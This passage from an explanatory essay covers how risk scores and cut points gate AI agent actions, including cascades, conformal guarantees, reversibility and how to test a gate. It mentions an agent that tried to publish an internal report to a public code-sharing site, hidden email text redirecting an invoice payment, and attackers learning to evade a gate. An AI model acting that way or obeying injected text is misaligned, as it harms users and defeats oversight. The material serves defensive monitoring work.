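The task was to recognize high-stakes requests. In one example, the cheap first model confidently misclassified a question about damaging somebody's car. A rule based on uncertainty would have kept that answer, although the expensive second model got it right. When each method could pass up to 35% of cases to the second model, the new method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than passing on the most uncertain cases. The advantage grew to 6.6 points when the second model was worse than the first overall.

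A second stage can also make mistakes on easy decisions. In *SFGA*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a gate that decides whether to buy a set of training data. It measures diversity, usefulness and repetition separately, and decides immediately only if the measurements are precise and agree. Otherwise, two language models argue for and against the purchase, and a third decides.

| Rule | Correct decisions | Cost per case |
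|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 75% | $0.004 |
| Escalate everything | 83% | $0.020 |
| Escalate at random, at the gate's budget | 82% | $0.017 |
| Escalate if measurements are imprecise or disagree | 90% | $0.017 |

Swapping the order of the two arguments changed the verdict in 52% of cases, which helps explain why escalating everything did worse than escalating selectively. But the test had only 60 cases, built from 12 artificial datasets, and the gate escalated 50 of the 60 cases.

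How much a cascade reduces the load on its second stage also depends on clean inputs. In *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026), a small model reduced the load on a larger one by 13–22%. When images were badly degraded, the small model sent nearly all of them to the larger one, and the reduction disappeared. Sending more cases on limits errors, but the operator needs enough capacity to process them. As with AttriGuard, the second stage cannot correct mistakes in cases it never receives. *Exstill* (2026) also notes this limit in a review of production safeguards.

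### Separate questions, combined by a rule

A gate can assess several questions separately and combine the answers with a rule. This helps when the score leaves out something the decision needs, such as the user's permission, because more evidence of the same kind would not supply it.

Anthropic describes an internal incident in which an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode denied the action. Suppose another gate had given it up to 25 points on each of four questions, with these invented ratings:

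| Question | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is harm? | 2 | The report is routine |
| How severe would it be? | 3 | It names no customers |
| How hard is it to undo? | 9 | The agent can delete the page, but not copies of it |
| Is authorization missing? | 25 | The user asked for an internal upload |
| **Total** | **39** | |

With cut points of 40 and 80, the gate allows the upload. Three good values have hidden the one that should have disqualified it.

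Changing the weights does not solve the problem. A single answer must be worth at least 80 points to force a block, and two questions cannot both be worth that much if the points add up to 100. If the designer lets the total exceed 100 and caps the score there, two middling answers worth 40 points each would also block a case.

A rule can treat some answers as decisive:

1. If the action would send private data to a public or untrusted destination, block it, whatever the user said.
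2. If the risk is critical, block it.
3. If the risk is high, allow it only if the user has clearly authorized it. Otherwise, ask the user.
4. Allow everything else.

The public upload fails at step 1, no matter how good the other answers are. An upload to the company's own drive passes step 1 and is allowed at step 4. The vague request to clean up old branches leads to a question at step 3, while the request to delete six named branches goes ahead without one.

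Step 1 resembles Anthropic's hard denials, the actions that auto mode never approves, and it depends on the same kind of check on where an upload is going. A user's permission cannot override a hard denial, even a mistaken one, so a user who still wants the action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

The other steps resemble the rule that the blog post *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* describes for OpenAI's Codex. The reviewing agent rates each action's risk as low, medium, high or critical. It always denies critical actions, and it approves high-risk ones only if the user has given sufficient authorization and no rule forbids them. OpenAI confirms that the reviewer can approve high-risk actions with sufficient authorization.

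The design may have changed during 2026. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026), an April post on the same weblog, lists a risk score among the reviewer's outputs. *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (2026), posted nine days later, lists a risk level and an authorization decision instead. The two posts may also describe the same output differently.

Separate questions can also catch unfamiliar cases. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) propose a gate for business processes that escalates a case if any of three conditions holds: it has too few precedents, past practice varies too much to predict the next step, or too much money is involved. Many precedents therefore cannot offset a large sum of money, as they could if the three measures were averaged into one score.

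The gate was applied to records of 251,734 purchases by a multinational company. In the most detailed description of the process, 1.7% of decisions had fewer than 50 precedents and 12.5% had fewer than 1,000, so the number of reviews depends heavily on how many precedents the operator requires. A purchase is also more likely to need review if it has more steps. If a gate escalated each step with an independent probability of 10%, 47% of six-step purchases would need a person at least once.

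Each added question brings its own errors. If legitimate actions have to pass four independent checks and each check wrongly stops 1% of them, the gate stops 3.9% of them overall. Some questions are also hard to answer even when asked separately. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent, and a separate question about consent would not have made those cases clearer.

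### Cut points that depend on what can be undone

Fixed cut points treat a command that deletes a scratch file like one that deletes a customer database. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that a gate should require more confidence for riskier actions and measure risk mainly by whether the action can be reversed. They give reversibility priority, where earlier proposals treat it as one factor among several, because it determines whether a mistake can be remedied.

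The cost formulas from earlier show how this would work. If a harmful action can be undone, only the part of the loss that remains afterwards counts. With the earlier costs of 100, 5 and 1, this gives:

| Recovery after a false allow | Remaining loss | Best rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Escalate between 1% and 80% |
| 95% of the loss | 5 | Escalate between 20% and 80% |
| 99% of the loss | 1 | Never escalate; block above 83% |

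The formulas also show why reversibility alone is not enough to set the lower cut point, which should depend on how large the unrecoverable loss is. Deleting a worthless file is permanent but harmless, and an outage can be expensive even if engineers can repair it. When Anthropic graded the harm in real coding sessions, it combined size and permanence on one scale, from 0 for a reversible change to a local file to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. A separate scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

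Blocking can cause irreversible losses too. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, an agent pays a deposit to reserve a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the process, but the user loses the deposit without being asked. A person might have negotiated, or accepted the loss of privacy. In the cost formulas, a false block in the middle of such a process counts as a much larger loss than one at the start. If that loss is 50 instead of 5, the upper cut point rises from 80% to 98%, and most of the cases that the gate would have blocked go to the user.

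Bhatia and Neuman also object to tuning any of these cut points, because an operator can check afterwards whether an action stayed within a budget, but nobody can observe whether it matched what the user had in mind. User feedback and approval rates measure what people tolerate. Testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, which suggests that approvals could be very misleading as training data.

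The objection is strongest for vague requests. If a user names six branches and the agent deletes a seventh, the mistake is clear. Ji and colleagues used fixed rules of this kind to determine which targets their prompts authorized. An operator can tune a gate on such cases, but the resulting cut point may not suit a request to "clean up". Bhatia and Neuman therefore want systems to report a definite pass or fail on the rules separately from an explicitly uncertain estimate of whether the action fits the user's intent.

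### Cut points with a statistical guarantee

An operator who chooses cut points by looking at past errors may get a set of cases that happens to flatter the gate. *Conformal risk control* corrects for this by adding one imaginary error to the count. For a limit on false allows, it works as follows:

1. Collect n harmful cases that played no part in building the score, and score them.
2. Choose α, the largest acceptable false-negative rate.
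3. Raise the lower cut point as far as possible while (k + 1)/(n + 1) stays at or below α, where k is the number of these cases that the gate would allow.

Suppose nine harmful cases score 22, 35, 41, 48, 56, 63, 70, 84 and 91, and the limit on false allows is 20%. If k is the number of these cases allowed, (k + 1)/10 must not exceed 0.2, so k can be at most 1. Setting the lower cut point at 35 allows only the case at 22. If a new harmful case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the ten gaps around the nine known scores. Two of those gaps lie below 35, so the chance of a false allow is 2 in 10.

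The same method sets the upper cut point. If nine legitimate cases score 5, 12, 18, 27, 33, 39, 47, 58 and 72, a 20% limit on false blocks puts it at 59. Halving both limits shows where the overlap goes:

| Limit on each error rate | Cut points | Harmful cases escalated (of 9) | Legitimate cases escalated (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35 and 59 | 4 | 3 |
| 10% | 22 and 73 | 7 | 6 |

The guarantee makes the error limits more trustworthy but doesn't help the score separate the classes, so stricter limits still send more cases to review. A score that separates the classes better would send fewer cases to review at the same limits.

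Small samples also restrict how low the limit can be. Even with no errors, the formula gives 1/(n + 1) for n harmful cases, so nine cases cannot support a limit below 10%. Anthropic's sample of 52 overeager actions could not support one below 1.9%, and a 1% limit needs at least 99 cases.

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which applies the method to language models that may decline to answer, warns that the rate in a particular test can exceed the target. In the example with nine harmful cases, there is a 44% chance that the true false-negative rate at the chosen cut point is above 20%.

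*Learn then Test* gives a stronger assurance. For each candidate cut point, it calculates how likely calibration results at least this good would be if the true error rate were too high. It accepts the cut point only if that probability is low, for example below 10%. The operator can test the cut points in an order fixed in advance, starting with the most cautious and stopping at the first failure. With an error limit of 20%, nine cases without a miss are too few, because a gate with a true error rate of 20% would produce that result 13% of the time. Eleven cases without a miss are enough, as are 18 with one miss.

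Pona and colleagues tested this on their cascade in 500 random splits of the data, with a target of at least 80% accuracy:

| Method | Trials that missed the target | Cases passed to the larger model | Trials that produced a usable cut point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept cut points that look good enough | 43.6% | 20.8% | 99.2% |
| Learn then Test | 5.6% | 45.2% | 66.0% |

The more reliable method passed on more than twice as many cases, and in a third of trials it found no acceptable cut point. These drawbacks are worse with a poor score. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that Learn then Test tends to choose overly cautious thresholds when a model's stated confidence is badly calibrated.

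A guarantee for a whole action can also hide failures in its most dangerous part. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that pays an invoice. The agent may take the amount from an email, but hidden text in that email should not determine which account receives the money. If fields such as the recipient make up 12% of all fields, a 1% limit on violations across all fields still permits a rate of about 8% among those fields. In one test, the gate allowed violations in only 2.9% of all fields, but it allowed every recipient field that an attacker had changed.

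Setting a separate limit for each kind of field fixes this, but each kind then needs its own calibration cases. With a 1% limit, violations in recipient fields stayed between 0.0% and 0.3% for six models, but the measure of useful work fell to 9–15%. The detector in that comparison had access to the attacker's text, which a real gate would not have. Credentials such as passwords were so rare that the smallest possible limit averaged 6.7% to 63.6%, depending on the model.

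All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. An attacker who studies the gate deliberately breaks that assumption. Rahman and colleagues found that their limits also held in tests with new kinds of attack, but they call this an empirical result and use the word "certificate" only when the assumption holds or the operator has recalibrated.

### Limited access as a fourth outcome

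Besides allowing, blocking or escalating a case, a gate can let it proceed in a way that reduces the harm it could do. For example, AEGIS can run an action under a time limit, and a bank can hold a payment before making it final. In Rahman and colleagues' design, the gate can replace a suspicious account number with one from a trusted source and leave the rest of the payment unchanged.

In the running example, suppose limited access costs 0.5 per case in inconvenience and prevents 95% of the harm. Its expected cost is then 0.5 + 5p, which is lower than the cost of allowing when p is above 0.5% and lower than the cost of a review when p is below 10%.

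| Action | Probability of harm | Cases | Harmful cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Below 0.5% | 74,400 | 93 |
| Limit | 0.5% to 10% | 23,800 | 486 |
| Escalate | 10% to 80% | 1,800 | 398 |
| Block | Above 80% | 26 | 23 |

The total cost falls from 32,400 to about 25,400, and the number of reviews from 16,500 to 1,800. Reviewers would find a harmful case about once in every four or five reviews instead of once in 20, which should make them more attentive. The result depends on how much harm the limits prevent. If they prevented only half, limited access would never be the best action at these costs once a case was doubtful enough to review, and it would hardly reduce the number of reviews.

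The sandbox around Codex, where more than nine in ten actions ran without review, works on this principle. If users get too many reviews, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises them to adjust the sandbox before making the reviewer more lenient. For instance, they can allow writing to one more folder or permit the exact command that runs a project's tests, but permitting every command that begins with "python" would remove the boundary.

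A denial can also steer an agent towards a less powerful action. Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result through a workaround, but to either continue in a materially safer way or ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. If the user disagrees with a denial, they can approve that exact action for one retry, which the reviewing agent still checks.

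Designers can also make more actions reversible by pairing each step with a *compensating action*, such as releasing money that the agent has reserved. Bhatia and Neuman want the permission to include this instruction, so that it still applies when another company's agent takes over the task. Some actions still can't be reversed, such as sending an email that someone has already read or paying a deposit that is forfeited under the contract. Bhatia and Neuman also suspect that easy recovery would tempt developers to check actions less carefully, because most of the consequences of mistakes would fall on someone else. Nobody has measured this effect in AI agents, but as a safeguard they propose recording every reversal against the agent that caused it, even if no harm remains.

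### The case for keeping one score

One score with two cut points has practical advantages that these designs give up. An auditor can plot both error rates for every possible cut point on a single page. An operator can respond to an attack by changing one number, and can predict from past cases how many more customers will have to wait. A customer who asks why a payment failed can get a short answer, and two similar cases get similar treatment.

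More complicated rules are also harder to test. Four questions with three possible answers each give 81 combinations. If the 1,000 harmful cases in the running example were spread evenly among them, each combination would have about 12. With 12 cases, conformal risk control cannot set a limit on false allows below 7.7%. Rules in ordinary language, like the custom policies for Codex, are easy to write, but a model has to interpret them, so changing one sentence may affect cases its author never considered.

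For a payment company with many labelled frauds and fairly uniform losses, these advantages may outweigh the errors that a single score adds. An operator that uses a few disqualifying conditions can check them first and score only the remaining cases, which keeps most of the advantages.

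## How can one tell whether a score is fit to gate access?

An operator who prefers a single score can test it before using it to make decisions. The score may be good enough for one action but not another. For instance, it might identify harmless cases well enough to allow them safely but rank the riskiest ones too poorly to justify blocking anyone automatically. The nine steps below therefore collect separate evidence for allowing and for blocking.

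### 1. Define the classes and choose who labels them

Every error rate depends on comparing the gate's actions with labels that people assigned. The operator should write down what counts as harmful before anyone looks at the scores, and decide whether cases that need a person's judgement form a third class. The people who label the cases should not see the scores, which might sway them.

Small labelling mistakes matter a lot when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are harmful, and a labeller recognizes all of them but also marks 1% of the legitimate cases as harmful. The "harmful" class then contains 199 cases, 99 of which are legitimate. A perfect gate would allow those 99 and appear to miss about half the harm. A second labeller could remove most of these mistakes by rechecking only the 199 cases.

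The labelling rule matters even when nobody makes a mistake. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) tests scores that predict whether a language model has answered a question correctly. In that paper, 81% of the answers counted as correct when a question could have several accepted answers, but only 74% of the same answers did when it could have just one.

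Labels from another model can be worse. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested Laya, a small open model that answers fixed questions about business records such as invoices and security alerts. The answers counted as correct came from a second language model, whose own answers agreed with each other only 73.5% of the time and which missed a duplicate invoice in one case. Laya matched this model's answers 76.7% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how often Laya was right. If Laya had flagged the duplicate invoice, the test would have counted its answer as wrong.

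### 2. Test on ordinary traffic and on matched pairs

A sample of ordinary traffic shows how often the gate will make mistakes in use, and matched pairs show what the score responds to. An operator needs both, because a score can do well on a broad test and badly on matched pairs, as Schwarz's probes did.

Ordinary traffic contains few harmful cases. If 1 case in 1,000 is harmful, someone has to label about 100,000 cases to find 100 of them. Operators can save work by labelling a larger share of the high-scoring cases, but they must then weight the results. Suppose a gate with one cut point handles a million cases in a month, and staff label 2,000 on each side of it:

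| Score | Cases | Labelled | Harmful cases found | Estimated harmful cases in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the cut point | 10,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Below the cut point | 990,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 990 |

The gate missed 2 of the 302 harmful cases that were labelled, or 0.7%. But each labelled case below the cut point represents 495 cases, while each one above it represents only five, so the weighted estimate is 990 misses out of 2,490 harmful cases, or 40%. This estimate is very rough because it depends on two cases, but the unweighted 0.7% is wrong. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains the same problem in medical studies that choose patients by outcome.

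### 3. Fix the cut points, then count every combination of class and action

The operator should choose the cut points on one set of cases and test them on another, because cut points tend to look better on the cases used to choose them.

Nandakishore's study shows how large this effect can be. The gate accepted Laya's decisions above a confidence cut point meant to keep errors among them to 10%. The error rate was 9.2% on the 200 cases used to choose the cut point and 14.0% on 200 others. A later analysis traced the problem to using the same cases both to recalibrate Laya's confidence and to choose the cut point. Nandakishore suggests using separate cases for the two tasks, or choosing a cut point at which the upper confidence limit on the error rate meets the target. The second rule would have given an error rate of 10.1% on the new cases.

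If the gate fails the test, the operator can choose new cut points, but has to test them on fresh cases.

The results belong in a table with one row for each true class and one column for each action. Suppose a company tests its gate on 10,000 legitimate actions and 200 harmful ones:

| | Allowed | Escalated | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate** | 9,460 | 500 | 40 |
| **Harmful** | 12 | 68 | 120 |

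The false-negative rate is 6% and the false-positive rate is 0.4%. The gate also escalates 5% of legitimate actions and 34% of harmful ones.

The AUC cannot replace this table. Four of the scores that Alves and Vermeersch tested had the same AUC of 0.80. At cut points where 95% of accepted answers were correct, they accepted 9%, 15%, 18% and 23% of all answers. Meeting a strict target depends on having few errors among the highest-scoring answers, but the AUC averages over the whole scale.

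### 4. Recalculate for the real base rate

A test set usually contains a larger share of harmful cases than real traffic does, so the operator has to recalculate what share of blocks would be correct. If π is the base rate, d the share of harmful cases that the gate blocks, and f the false-positive rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Anthropic reported that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of benign actions and missed 17% of overeager ones, so it blocked 83% of the latter. If those rates held for all traffic, 100,000 actions would give:

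| Dangerous actions | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct | Dangerous actions among those allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% | 1 in 59,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% | 1 in 5,900 |
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% | 1 in 580 |

When dangerous actions become more common, a larger share of the blocks are correct, but a larger share of the allowed actions are dangerous. The same gate can therefore be reliable enough to allow actions at one company and to block them at another.

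Whether 17% precision is acceptable depends on how much harm a false block causes. A blocked coding agent usually tries another approach, so five false blocks for each correct one may be tolerable. A bank that froze accounts with the same precision would lock out five honest customers for every criminal.

### 5. State the uncertainty

Anthropic's 17% corresponds to nine misses among 52 overeager actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share that auto mode lets through runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

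If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the results in step 4 are more sensitive to uncertainty in the false-positive rate than in the miss rate, even though the 0.4% false-positive estimate comes from 10,000 actions. Raising the miss rate from 9% to 30% lowers the share of blocks that are correct from 19% to 15%. Raising the false-positive rate across its interval, from about 0.29% to 0.54%, lowers that share from 22% to 13%.

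A score can have a nonzero miss rate even if a test finds no misses. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. A test with no misses in 52 cases is compatible with a miss rate of almost 6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an operator needs about 300 cases without a miss.

These formulas overstate precision when decisions are related. In Nandakishore's test, every case supplied five decisions about the same record. Treating the five as a group made the confidence interval for accuracy about 19% wider, so 1,000 decisions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. An operator with many actions from a few users has the same problem.

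A gate should pass only if the unfavourable end of the confidence interval meets the target. Chatrath and colleagues applied this rule to their clinical audit, where agents' verdicts and clinicians' reviews together had to be right at least 76% of the time. With the model GLM-5.2, the estimated accuracy was 76.2%, but the lower confidence limit was 72.5%, so the gate failed. Better clinicians could not have changed this result, because the gate sent them only 10.9% of the cases.

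### 6. Check calibration and resolution separately

A calibrated score can still be useless for a gate. Suppose 20 of 100 cases are harmful and score A gives every case a 20% probability of harm. Score A is perfectly calibrated, but no cut point can separate one case from another. It lacks *resolution*, meaning it does not sort cases into groups with different rates of harm.

The *Brier score* combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, so lower values are better. To separate the two properties, one puts cases with the same stated probability into a group and calculates

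Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty.

- The reliability error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its actual rate of harm.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's actual rate of harm and the overall rate.
- Uncertainty is the overall rate multiplied by one minus that rate. It is the same for every score.

Both averages weight each group by its number of cases. Suppose score B gives 80 of the 100 cases a 35% probability of harm, though only 4 of them (5%) are harmful. It gives the other 20 a 50% probability, though 16 of them (80%) are harmful.

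| Score | Reliability error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B after recalibration | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

A and B have the same Brier score, but only B is useful. B separates cases into two groups with very different risks, and the operator can fix its calibration by replacing 35% with 5% and 50% with 80%. Replacing A's number wouldn't improve it, because every case would still get the same number.

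Alves and Vermeersch found almost the same pattern in real scores. They had Gemma 2, a small language model with 2 billion parameters, answer 10,705 test questions, nearly all of them about a given passage of text. A gate would accept answers with high confidence and send the rest to a person. They mainly compared the model's stated confidence with a trained readout, a probe that predicts whether an answer is correct. The calibration error below is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

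| Source of the confidence score | AUC | Calibration error | Resolution | Answers accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readout | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.064 | 62.1% |
| Probabilities of the words in the answer | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.051 | 15.4% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 grading its answer in a second step | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.5% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0% |

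The stated confidence had one of the lowest calibration errors but also the lowest resolution. It took only eight different values, mostly close to the overall accuracy, and no cutoff could make 90% of the accepted answers correct. The trained readout ranked answers best but was much worse calibrated, because its confidence was too low. A standard rescaling reduced its calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 and its Brier score from 0.16, the same as a constant score's, to 0.09, without changing the ranking.

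These results are more useful for deciding how to test a score than for deciding which one to buy. The study covers one small model and tests whether scores predict wrong answers, not harm. The researchers work for the consulting company that funded it. On the 164 questions without a passage, the trained readout showed no clear advantage over Gemma 2's grading of its own answers.

Calibration can also differ between tasks. Laya's calibration error was 0.07 on these questions but 0.21 on Nandakishore's business records. There, its confidence averaged 55%, although it matched the labels 77% of the time. Nandakishore found that rescaling every confidence with a single number cut the error on new cases from 0.20 to 0.04 but barely improved the ranking.

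Recalibration changes what a cut point means, so an operator who recalibrates a score must choose the cut points again. Before recalibration, a cut point of 0.70 accepted 19% of Laya's decisions, and 0.5% of those were wrong. After recalibration with the method that Nandakishore's rules had selected, the same cut point accepted 67% of decisions, and 14% of those were wrong.

### 7. Measure the review band and the reviewers

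A gate can meet strict error limits by escalating almost everything, so the size of its review band should be reported with its error rates. Each of Nandakishore's cases required five decisions, and one version of the gate accepted a case only if Laya's confidence was at least 80% on all five. It accepted 11 of 200 cases, and 14.5% of the decisions in those 11 were wrong. About 53% of single decisions reached 80% confidence, so if the five were independent, only about 4% of cases would pass.

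The share of harmful actions in the escalation band depends on the base rate. If 1 in 1,000 of the actions at the company from step 3 is harmful, its gate escalates about 5,030 of every 100,000 actions, including 34 of the 100 harmful ones, so reviewers would see one harmful action in about 150. If they caught half of those 34, the other 17 would get through in addition to the 6 that the gate allows without review, and the whole system would miss 23% of harmful actions.

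Measuring the reviewers' catch rate on real cases would take a long time, because it would take about 15,000 reviews to find 100 harmful actions. The company could instead plant 100 known harmful actions, which would give the catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. But planting them all among 5,000 real reviews would make harmful actions four times as common. People notice common targets more easily than rare ones, so the measured rate would probably be too high. The company should therefore spread the planted cases over a longer period.

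Calculating in advance how good the reviewers must be also helps. Chatrath and colleagues calculate that, at their 76% target, clinicians would have to resolve at least 68% of the cases they received from Claude Sonnet 5, 81% of those from GPT-5.4 and 89% of those from GPT-5.6 Luna, a rate that leaves little room for reviewer fatigue.

### 8. Plan for outcomes that nobody will see

Nobody learns what a blocked action would have done, a problem researchers call *selective labels*. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes it for bail decisions, where a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that person. The cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample of all cases.

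Suppose 1,000 cases have a score of 60. Reviewers allow 800 of them, of which 16 (2%) turn out to be harmful, and refuse the other 200. An analyst who applies the 2% rate to all 1,000 cases would expect 20 harmful ones. But the reviewers may have noticed something the score leaves out, just as a judge may react to a defendant's behaviour in court. If 60 of the refused cases were harmful, a new gate that allowed every case with this score would let through 76 harmful cases rather than the 20 the analyst expected.

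*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* reports that statistical corrections often fail to solve this problem, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. A common correction gives extra weight to allowed cases that resemble the blocked ones, but if a gate blocks every case above a fixed cutoff, that range has no allowed cases to weight.

Random audits can supply some of the missing outcomes. For allowed cases, the operator sends a random sample to a careful reviewer. Alves and Vermeersch recommend this for some high-confidence answers, to notice changes and to collect training data. But a small sample is not enough. The company's gate allows about 94,500 of every 100,000 actions, and only 6 of those are harmful. An audit of 1,000 allowed actions would probably find no harmful ones, and that result would still be compatible with nearly 300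 harmful actions among the 94,500. The audit would be more informative if the operator took more of the sample from just below the lower cut point and weighted the results as in step 2.

Auditing blocked cases is riskier, because the direct method is to let some of them through. At auto mode's rates, if 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, releasing a random 5% of blocked actions would mean about 24 releases per 100,000 actions, about 4 of them dangerous. That may be acceptable for small payments or inside a sandbox, but not for deleting a customer database. For irreversible actions, an expert can investigate a random sample of blocks without releasing them. The expert's opinion is weaker evidence than an outcome, but it is better than assuming every block was correct.

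### 9. Recheck after changes

A cut point can fail on new traffic even when the score ranks answers almost as well as before. When Alves and Vermeersch applied their trained readout to six new collections of questions, its AUC fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. But with the old cut point of 0.5, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 5% to 12%. Even with new cut points, the readout could accept only 20.7% of answers at 95% accuracy, down from 62.1%. This was partly because the new questions were harder, and Gemma 2 answered only 65% of them correctly.

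Laya was less accurate outside its usual tasks. Nandakishore wrote 120 claims about invented business documents and asked Laya whether the documents supported them. Laya was right 62% of the time, compared with 86% on the original yes-or-no questions. None of the cut points tried kept errors to 10% of accepted answers.

Overall figures can also hide differences between groups. At the same cut point, 14.7% of Laya's accepted decisions about security incidents were wrong, compared with 8.6% for invoices. An operator should make the same comparison for groups of users, but estimates for small groups are uncertain. A group with 30 harmful cases and no misses could still have a true miss rate of 10%. A difference that is not due to chance may still come from the labels. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that observational data alone cannot show whether two groups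 truly differ or whether people labelled them differently.

People also adapt to a gate. Suppose half of the company's harmful users learn to get scores like those of ordinary users. The share of harmful actions that the gate allows would rise from 6% to about 50%, and it would block half as many harmful actions as before. An operator who watched only the number of blocks might conclude that attacks had become rarer. Random audits of allowed actions could reveal the change.

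Some changes don't require a full retest. Chatrath and colleagues suggest recalculating from existing records if only the targets or costs change. If the definition of success changes, the operator can regrade the stored cases, provided the records contain enough information to apply the new definition. A new model, new tools or different traffic requires new runs.

### Compare the gate with having none

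A gate can pass an error limit and still do more damage than it prevents. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a measure for medical tests, *net benefit*, that makes this comparison. For a gate that allows or blocks, it is

net benefit = (correct blocks − w × false blocks) / all cases,

where w is the cost of a false block divided by the cost of a false allow. If missing a harmful case is four times as bad as a false block, w is ¼, and blocking is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds 20%.

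With the costs used earlier, 100 for a false allow and 5 for a false block, w is 0.05. Per 100,000 actions, with 100 dangerous ones and auto mode's error rates, the net benefit is:

| Rule | Calculation | Net benefit per 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 0 |
| Auto mode | 83 − 0.05 × 400 | 63 |
| Block everything | 100 − 0.05 × 99,900 | −4,895 |

Auto mode would do as much good as a gate that stopped 63 dangerous actions and made no false blocks. Allowing everything would be better than using auto mode if a false block did more than about a fifth as much harm as a false allow.

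Net benefit can also help show which model to use when one ranks cases better but is less well calibrated. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* gives a prostate cancer example in which one model had the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't tell from those two facts which model to use, but net benefit compares the decisions that follow from each.

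The cost calculation for a three-way gate also needs a term for reviews. At the earlier price of 1 per review, the company's 5,030 reviews cost as much as 50 false allows. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, those reviews cover only 34 harmful actions, so even reviewers who caught all of them would not be worth the cost. If 1 in 100 is harmful, about the same number of reviews would cover 340 harmful actions, and reviewers who caught half of them would easily be worth the cost.

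### Reach a verdict

In *Decision curve analysis revisited*, Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) distinguish the net benefit for treated patients from the net benefit for untreated patients. An operator should likewise judge blocking and allowing separately.

Suppose the company accepts at most 10% false allows and 1% false blocks. The upper confidence limits on the gate's error rates are just under 10% and about 0.5%, so it meets both requirements. The gate could allow low-scoring actions automatically if it also passed on matched pairs and in audits. Automatic blocking is more doubtful, because only 13% of blocks would be correct if 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. That could be acceptable for an agent that can try something else, but not for a customer who would lose access to an account.

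| Verdict | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Fit only to rank cases for review | Reviewers find clearly more harmful cases among high scores than in a random sample of the same size, but no cut point meets either error limit with confidence. |
| Fit to allow automatically | With the lower cut point fixed in advance, the upper confidence limit on the false-negative rate meets the target on ordinary traffic and in each important group. Matched pairs reveal no common kind of harm that the gate misses, and audits of allowed cases agree. |
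| Fit to block automatically | With the upper cut point fixed in advance, the upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate meets the target. At the real base rate, enough blocks are correct to justify their consequences. Experts check a random sample of blocks. |
| Fit for both | The score meets both sets of requirements. Reviewers can handle the cases in between, and their measured catch rate makes the review band worth its cost. |
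| Unfit | The score finds no more harm than random selection on the traffic it will face, its ranking depends on features unrelated to harm, or nobody can supply labels good enough to test it. |
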